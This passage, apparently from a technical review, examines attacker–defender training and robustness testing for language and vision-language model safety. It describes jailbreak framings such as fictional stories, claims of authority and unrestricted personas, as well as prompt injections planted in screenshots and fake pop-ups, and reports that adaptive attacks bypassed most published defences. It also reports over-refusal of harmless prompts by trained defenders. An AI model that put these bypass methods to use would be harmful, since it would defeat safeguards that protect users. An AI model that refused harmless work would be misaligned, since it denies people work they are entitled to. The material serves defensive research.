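| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Replay helped both models, but self-play without it had already achieved nearly all of the reduction. Some of that reduction may come from over-refusal. The system trains only on harmful goals and gives refusals the full reward, so the reward doesn't discourage refusing everything. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, an over-refusal test. Four other defences refused more, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the untrained model.

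They also argue that replay prevents cycling. Without replay, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirrored each other and fluctuated around 0.5, which they interpret as repeated forgetting. But the two rewards for any new attack always add up to 1, so they would mirror each other even if the defender forgot nothing. A level trend could also mean that both sides were improving at the same pace. A cross-play table would distinguish the two explanations.

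This kind of replay gives only limited protection against forgetting, because an attack leaves the pool once the defender earns at least 0.5 on a replay. In the invented example, the stories would probably leave after round 1. They would then be missing from the pool when their success rate recovered to 70%, and would return only if the attacker happened to write them again. CEMMA's archive avoids this by keeping every successful attack. A developer could also retest solved attacks periodically and train again on any that work again.

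Neither kind of memory cures mode collapse. If the attacker has only ever told stories, the pool contains only stories.

### Giving the attacker a head start

Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone, then alternate between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. When both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

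The head start seems to make the defender safer. Without it, attack success averaged over three runs rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. The runs without a head start differed widely on WildJailbreak, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A stronger attacker doesn't necessarily use more varied attacks. In the best result with staged training, attack success against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weaker result on DAN. AdvGame, which trains the same defender model with a different method, reached 10.3% on DAN, so the model can resist more of these attacks.

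They also stop training once the attacker's reward levels off, since further training could make the defender overfit to the few framings the attacker still uses.

### Letting a separate attacker find its own strategies

The attacker in CHASE is a separate model that has no access to the defender's weights or reasoning. It receives no example jailbreaks, so it has to find its own. Its reward multiplies a score for getting past the defender by a score for how well the answer fulfils the original request, so an attack that changes the subject gets a low reward.

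To test whether these attacks were better training material than a fixed collection, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender in the same way on attacks from PAIR. In PAIR, a published method, a language model revises an attack after each refusal. They tested both defenders with five attack methods, including PAIR, and measured how convincing and specific the harmful answers were. That measure fell by 43.2% for the CHASE defender and by 28.6% for the one trained on PAIR.

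The CHASE defender had not trained on any of the five methods, so this is good evidence that its training carried over to other attacks. Results improved most against three methods that disguise or reframe a request, but they got worse against translation into less common languages on one of the two test sets, where the measure rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the wider protection to framings that many attack methods share. If they are right, a narrow attacker can still be useful when the framing it uses most is also common among real adversaries. The defender would still be vulnerable to other approaches, such as translation. The researchers don't report a diversity score for their attacker, so the experiment doesn't show that its attacks were more varied than PAIR's.

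The experiment also doesn't show whether using separate models helped, because it had no version with shared weights. In other studies, separation alone did not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues split their single model into a separate attacker and defender, average attack success against Qwen2.5-7B was 6.2%, compared with 2.0% for the shared model. La Malfa and colleagues found that separate adapters helped a small model and slightly hurt a larger one.

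### Different words, same strategy

Rewarding variety is more direct, but the result depends on which kind of variety the reward measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that act on token entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next words. One adds a bonus when entropy at the start of an attack gets too low. The other, OPEFO, rebalances the training signal between tokens that raise entropy and tokens that lower it. They trained three attackers for 200 steps each.

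| Measure | Neither method | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Overlap in wording (self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Diversity by sentence embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus made the wording more varied and slightly raised the embedding score, but it lowered attack success by about ten percentage points. A larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found screenplays, documentaries and training courses alongside the thrillers, but every attack still presented the harmful request as part of an innocent fictional or professional project. OPEFO left the thrillers almost unchanged.

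Wang and colleagues report that their attacks are as varied as those of Jailbreak-R1, a system with an explicit diversity reward, and conclude that self-play is enough to produce different strategies. Their evidence is self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the attacks share. An attacker could score well by telling the same kind of story with new characters each time, so claims about strategy based on wording alone call for caution.

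Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies instead of new wording, but didn't test this. Successful attacks that use the same strategy could share one reward. In the example with 16 attacks, the six successful stories would split one point, and so would the four successful claims of authority. Each strategy would then earn one point from eight attacks, so GRPO would favour neither, although it would still reinforce the successes within each. If 12 of the 16 attacks were stories and both strategies still had some successes, training would push the attacker back towards claims of authority.

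Rewarding rare strategies works only if a judge can tell strategies apart. Otherwise, an attacker might learn to add a sentence about its credentials to the usual story and collect the reward. The categories are also partly a matter of choice, since a thriller and a training course could count as one strategy, placing a request in context, or as two. For training a defender, it is useful to treat two attacks as the same strategy if practice against one also protects against the other, because the defender then gains little from seeing both.

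### Comparing attacks that use pictures

An image's appearance, like a prompt's wording, can be a misleading guide to the kind of attack it contains. The same planted instruction could appear on a receipt or in a banner ad, and an image encoder would probably represent the two pictures very differently. Two nearly identical photographs of a desk could contain different attacks if one has an instruction on a sticky note and the other has faint noise computed to change the model's answer.

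SecTOW's diversity monitor compares only the wording of questions, which covers everything its attacker can change. For an attacker that also edits or generates pictures, a diversity measure would have to compare several things:

- what the picture shows and what any writing in it tells the model to do
- where the attacker made the change, and whether it added, removed or altered something
- what the picture contributes to the attack, such as the harmful part of a request, a planted instruction or a distraction
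- how the picture and the text work together
- what the attack is meant to make the defender do

A single diversity score that averages over scenes, instructions and image edits would hide which of them varies. An attacker that plants the same instruction in a hundred different scenes would score as diverse because the scenes differ. Separate counts would be more informative. For an image editor like the one Bao and colleagues trained, they could show how often it added, removed or replaced objects.

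A developer could also compare attacks by their effects. The developer would run each attack against several defenders and record the results as a row in a cross-play table. If two attacks beat the same defenders, and training a defender on either one stops both, they probably exploit the same weakness, even if they look different. This works for text, pictures and combinations of the two without a list of strategies. But it requires many more runs and can't separate attacks that succeed against every defender in the set.

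## Testing whether the defender withstands attacks it was not trained on

A varied attacker exposes the defender to more kinds of attack, but still only some of those an adversary might try. To find out how the defender handles the others, a developer has to test it on attacks it was not trained on. The meaning of a good result depends on how much those attacks differ from the ones used in training. Researchers first encountered this problem with image classifiers, where adversarial training failed to generalize in two separate ways.

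### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training that runs too long can make a network worse at withstanding attacks on new pictures. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on small colour photographs with adversarial noise of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Its error on attacked test pictures fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though its loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the test error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%.

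In robust overfitting, further training makes the network more resistant to attacks on its training images but less resistant to attacks on new ones. The kind of attack is the same in both cases.

The best remedy they found was to stop training early and keep the version of the model that best resisted attacks on pictures outside the training data. With early stopping, the standard method from 2017 reached an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that researchers had considered a substantial advance. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) later gave theoretical results suggesting that a large enough network can avoid robust overfitting under certain conditions, but that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

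A language-model defender might overfit in the same way. The training attacks would succeed less and less often while other attacks succeeded more often. SecTOW's stopping rules monitor the attacker's diversity and the defender's over-refusal, so they could miss this. A developer can catch it by testing each round's defender on attacks kept out of training. The final test then needs different attacks, because the developer has used these to choose the defender.

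### Robustness to one kind of change

A classifier can also resist one kind of change to a picture but fail against another. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers call this overfitting to the type of change used in training, too. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to one type can even require vulnerability to another.

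The proof uses a simple task in which a classifier has to tell class +1 from class −1 using one strong clue, which usually equals the class, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 100 weak clues, each mostly random but averaging 0.2 in the direction of the class. For class +1, their sum averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. One adversary may change every clue by up to 0.4. Another may change the clues by a total of up to 2, and can apply the whole change to one clue.

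| The classifier relies on | Every clue changes by 0.4 | One clue changes by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The strong clue | 1 becomes 0.6, so the answer stays right | 1 becomes −1, so the answer is wrong |
| The sum of the weak clues | The average sum goes from 20 to −20, so the answer is usually wrong | The average sum goes from 20 to 18, so the answer usually stays right |

Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier, including one that mixes the clues, has an average error of at least 50% over the two adversaries, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

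The effect is less extreme on real pictures. On handwritten digits and small photographs, training on several kinds of change at once usually raised the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training on each kind alone. One network trained on three kinds of noise did much worse on the digits. It seemed to resist all three, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. Training had made the gradients useless for finding attacks without removing the weaknesses, a failure known as gradient masking. An attacker model can also fail to find weaknesses that are still there.

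Tramèr and Boneh also found that an adversary who combined a small rotation with noise could do better than one who had to choose between them. Testing text attacks and image attacks separately could therefore miss a failure that appears only when an adversary combines them.

Robustness does sometimes carry over to attacks the defender was not trained on. SafeMLLM trained its defenders on noise in embeddings, and they also resisted harmful words written in pictures. Developers have to measure whether this happens for their own defender.

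### Six tests in rising order of difficulty

The following tests move step by step away from the training attacks.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks from the training attacker | The defender learned more than the exact inputs it saw | Everything that this attacker doesn't produce |
| A held-out attack family | Practice against some kinds of attack protects against another | Families that differ more from the training attacks |
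| A held-out channel, such as images after training on text | Resistance doesn't depend on where the attack appears | Other channels, and attacks that combine channels |
| An attacker absent from training | The result doesn't depend on one attacker's habits | Attacks aimed at this particular defender |
| An adaptive attack | A particular search failed within its budget | Better searches and larger budgets |
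| Human attackers | These people failed with the time and access they had | More skilled or more persistent people |

The order is only approximate. People are good at inventing cover stories but can't work out pixel noise by hand, so a vision-language defender that withstands attacks from a human team still needs to be tested against a gradient search.

Cross-play tables belong to the easiest test, and so do OpenAI's held-out tests of GPT-5.6 that used GPT-Red's attacks.

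To hold out a family of attacks for testing, the developer has to group attacks by how they work. If the training data contains stories about a company policy, a test set of claims to official authority isn't really new, because both work in a similar way. CEMMA's "out-of-distribution" tests mostly had this problem.

Testing on a held-out channel needs similar care. SecTOW's result on FigStep isn't a clean test of transfer from text to images, because the defender's cold start had already included pictures with writing. One useful control is to give the defender the same planted instruction twice, once as text and once printed in a picture. The developer should also ask the defender to copy out the words in the picture, because a model that can't read the instruction will seem to resist it.

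Adaptive tests start with a frozen defender. The adversary then learns how the defence works, tries attacks on it and improves them. A developer with a working training loop already has most of what this requires, and can train a new attacker from a different starting model against the frozen defender.

### A failure on the easiest test

A defender can fail against new attacks even when they come from a familiar source. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to choose actions on phone screens. Their dataset has 840 tasks. A language model wrote misleading text for the parts of each screen that an outsider could control, such as a post or a product description.

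The model was trained on 80% of the tasks and tested on the rest. One version learned only from clean screens, and another learned to give the correct action on attacked screens. The misled rate is the share of attacked tests in which the model took the action the planted text was meant to cause. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on clean screens | Trained on attacked screens |
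|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 32.34 | 49.52 | 50.79 |
| Correct under attack | 22.98 | 24.88 | 30.00 |
| Misled | 27.86 | 46.43 | 32.98 |

Adversarial training cut the misled rate by 13 points compared with clean training, but the original model was misled less often than either trained version. The original model also chose the wrong action on two thirds of the clean screens, so few people would want to use it. Clean training may have made the model more likely to act on whatever the screen shows, which helps it complete both ordinary tasks and those planted by an attacker.

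These attacks came from a fixed dataset, and the model learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't test an attacker that learns. It does show why a robustness test needs a control model trained on clean data. Without one, a developer might blame adversarial training for a weakness that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

Liu and colleagues also varied how the agent received the screen's contents. GPT-4o, without any extra training, followed the planted text 29% of the time when it read a text description of the screen, 42% when it saw a screenshot and 44% when it had both. Testing such an agent on text alone would underestimate how often it follows planted text when it also sees screenshots.

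### Fixed attacks on nine models

A developer can test the defender on attacks it was not trained on by using a public benchmark, as long as the benchmark is kept out of the training data. For *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 1,083 test cases by adding fake alerts, dialogs and notices to tasks on websites, desktop computers, phones, documents and videos. They used the same attacks on nine vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate averaged 55% and reached 88% for GLM-4.6V on videos.

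In the website, desktop and phone tasks, an attack succeeds only if the model's predicted click lands on the planted button. One model wrote that it would click "AUTHORIZE" on a fake dialog but gave coordinates outside the button, so the attack counted as a failure even though the model had accepted the instruction.

In addition to the attack success rate, Wang and colleagues report a semantic compromise rate, which also counts cases in which the attack changed the model's intention or disrupted the user's task. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks, the attack success rate was 43% and the semantic compromise rate was 79%. The wider measure includes agents that only got confused, so obedience to the attack doesn't explain the whole gap. But a low attack success rate can clearly be due in part to the defender clicking inaccurately, and such a defender might become less safe as its clicking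 improves.

The agents' standard instructions made the attacks easier. The desktop agents' instructions, for instance, told them to trust prompts on the screen. With more neutral instructions, average attack success fell only to 51%. A short instruction to prioritise safety lowered it to 20%. A trained defender should at least do better than its untrained version with that safety instruction. The main results don't show how often agents given this instruction still finished tasks without attacks, so some of the improvement may come from refusing ordinary dialogs.

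### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Fixed attacks can make a weak defence look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, all on text. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
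|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Stresses the user's task in the prompt | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detects attacks with a separate model | Above 90% for each |
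| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The contrast is clearest where both kinds of attack used the same benchmark. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% against the two prompting defences in the first row. The defences faced different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them.

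One of the adaptive methods is much like the attackers in earlier sections. A language model had five attempts at each case, saw the response and a score after each attempt, and went through 32 of these sessions. GRPO then updated its weights. Other attacks came from evolutionary search, gradient search and people. The researchers checked the successes by hand, since a search can also find inputs that only fool an automatic judge.

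None of the 12 defences trained a model against a learning attacker the way SecTOW or GPT-Red does. Nasr and colleagues argue that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the training loop optimised the attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack it used. Their argument supports attacker–defender training, but it also suggests that the defender may not withstand kinds of attack that were absent from its training.

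Data Sentinel illustrates the risk of relying on the training loop alone. It trained its detector with a min-max objective to make it sensitive to adaptive attacks. Some attacks still evaded the detector by redefining the user's task in a way it didn't detect as a change. Perhaps the search during training had never covered such attacks.

Human attackers did better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and at least one person beat each challenge. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human group 100%. The comparison favors the human group, because a case counted as a success if any one member solved it. But an adversary also needs only one success, so a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a determined group of people would fail.

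### Adaptive attacks on agents that read screenshots

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) reports a similar test on web agents. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has 360 attack pages, half for agents that see only a screenshot and half for agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each half covers every combination of ten websites, six pop-up notices and three harmful outcomes.

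The notices look ordinary, such as one asking the user to sign in again. The button leads to a malicious download, a fake sign-in form or a fake permission request, but the screenshot doesn't show the button's address. An attack succeeds if the agent requests the file, types into the form or grants the permission before the defence intervenes.

For the adaptive attacks, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters revised the notice's wording and chose among a few backgrounds. This model had information about how the defence worked and access to its responses, but not to its weights. The search allowed at most ten attempts per page, including the original version. Zhang and colleagues then ran the selected page three more times.

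Adapting the pages raised average attack success from 81% to 92% against agents that had the list of page elements (11 defences), and from 78% to 92% against agents that saw only screenshots (10 defences). The next table shows some of the screenshot-only results. Its first column of results comes from VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the malicious task.

| Defence | Explicit pop-ups | Disguised pop-ups, original | Disguised pop-ups, adapted |
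|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a detector | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of caution | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The explicit pop-ups covered only downloads, and only the agent's first click counted, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little. The large differences reveal two problems. WARD-2B stopped every explicit pop-up but almost none of the disguised ones, even before anyone adapted them. Its developers had hardened it against adaptive text attacks, but this evidently didn't prepare it for a harmless-looking notice in a screenshot.

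SnapGuard held up much better when the attack family changed but failed once the search adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity. That check happened to catch the original pages, which were plain, but the search could change their backgrounds.

Adapted pages also worked on other agents. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had fooled the original agent at least twice in three runs and tried them on agents built on two other models, with the same defences in place. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%. An adversary could therefore develop an attack on one agent and use it on another.

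They also fine-tuned WARD-2B on their attack pages. The new detector stopped all the attacks in both settings, but its false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot-only agents and to 76.7% for the others. This test reused the original attack pages and did not run a new adaptive search against the new detector, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would stop new attacks. The false alarms suggest that it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

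All the defences in AdaptiveVPI were additions to an ordinary agent. It is unknown how an agent trained against a learning attacker would do on these pages, but the benchmark would be a demanding test for DMAST, whose agent also reads screenshots.

### Raising the cost of an attack

A developer might argue that a defence is worth having even if an adaptive attack can break it, because such attacks take skill, time and money, and most adversaries won't make the effort. Nasr and colleagues do consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their tests don't measure this benefit, because they gave the adversary ample computing power to find out whether each defence would break at all.

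How much protection a higher attack cost provides depends on what the adversary gains from a successful attack. Suppose a defence lowers the success rate of each attempt from 20% to 1%. The average number of attempts needed for a success then rises from 5 to 100. At ten cents per attempt, the average cost of a success rises from $0.50 to $10, which won't deter someone who wants a victim's card details.

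If the service blocks an account after ten suspicious attempts, the same defence helps far more, cutting the chance of a success within those ten attempts from 89% to less than 10%. However, an adversary writing prompt injections may be able to practise on a private copy of the agent, where nobody counts the attempts, and publish only the version that works.

To support the claim that a defence makes attacks take more effort, a developer would have to report how many attempts, how much computing and how many hours of human work the first success takes, with and without the defence. The adversaries should have the same skills and goals in both cases. The report should include cases where nobody succeeded within the budget, since leaving them out would understate the effort required.

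The effort needed to repeat an attack matters too. An attack that took a week to find requires little effort per user if it then works on thousands of them. AdaptiveVPI's results are discouraging because a fairly small model usually succeeded within ten attempts, and the resulting pages also worked on other agents.

### What zero successes can hide

Suppose 80 attacks all fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

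$$(1-p)^{80}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/80} \approx 3.7\%$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as 3.7%. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit.

An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed at least once if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table combines the two calculations.

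| Attempts in the test, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost 100% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 98% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

A developer who wants to promise that there is at most a 5% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed needs to see about 6,000 attacks fail in a row. Many tests in this field, including CEMMA's, use fewer than 100 prompts.

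Real attempts are rarely independent. MMA-SafetyBench's 209 desktop cases come from only 42 tasks, and its 191 video cases from 13 videos. If a model resisted all 209 desktop attacks, the formula would give an upper bound of 1.4%. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, there would be only 42 independent results, and the bound would be 6.9%.

A defender with an average attack success rate of 1% might fail at random on 1% of attempts at any request, or it might always fail on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. Repeating an attack helps the adversary in the first case, while in the second the adversary is certain to succeed once it finds the weak request. Testing each request several times and reporting results for each one would distinguish the two cases.

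Above all, the calculation covers only attacks drawn from the same source as the test. If 6,000 attacks from the training attacker fail, the bound applies to that attacker's next attack, but not to attacks from a person with a new idea or from a search that learns from each failure.

Judge errors matter more as the true attack success rate falls. GPT-5, the judge in MMA-SafetyBench, disagreed with human reviewers on 10 of 300 cases. An error rate of 3% has little effect when half the attacks succeed, but it could hide a true success rate of 1% or make a rate of zero look like 1%. If a judge misses half of all successful attacks, finding no successes in 80 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

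### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

These questions apply to text and multimodal defenders alike.

- Where did the test attacks come from? If the training attacker, its templates or its starting examples also supplied the test, the result may not extend beyond them.
- Which channels could the adversary use? A claim about a vision-language model needs tests with text, with pictures and with both together.
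- Could the adversary adapt to the finished defender? The claim should state how much the adversary knew, how many attempts it had and whether people took part.
- What is the comparison? The most informative controls are the same model with a safety prompt, the same model trained on clean data, and the same model trained against a frozen attacker.
- How many separate tasks did the test include, and does the success rate count single attempts or the best of several?
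- Does the defender refuse harmless requests that resemble the attacks? In AdaptiveVPI, the detectors raised no alarms on clean pages and cookie banners, but such pages say little about harmless pop-ups that look like the attacks.
- Has the defender lost ability? It should still finish ordinary tasks, read small print in pictures and click accurately, because a loss of any of these can lower the attack success rate without making the defender safer.
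- Who judged the responses? The claim is stronger if the judge played no part in training and people also checked some of the responses it passed as safe.
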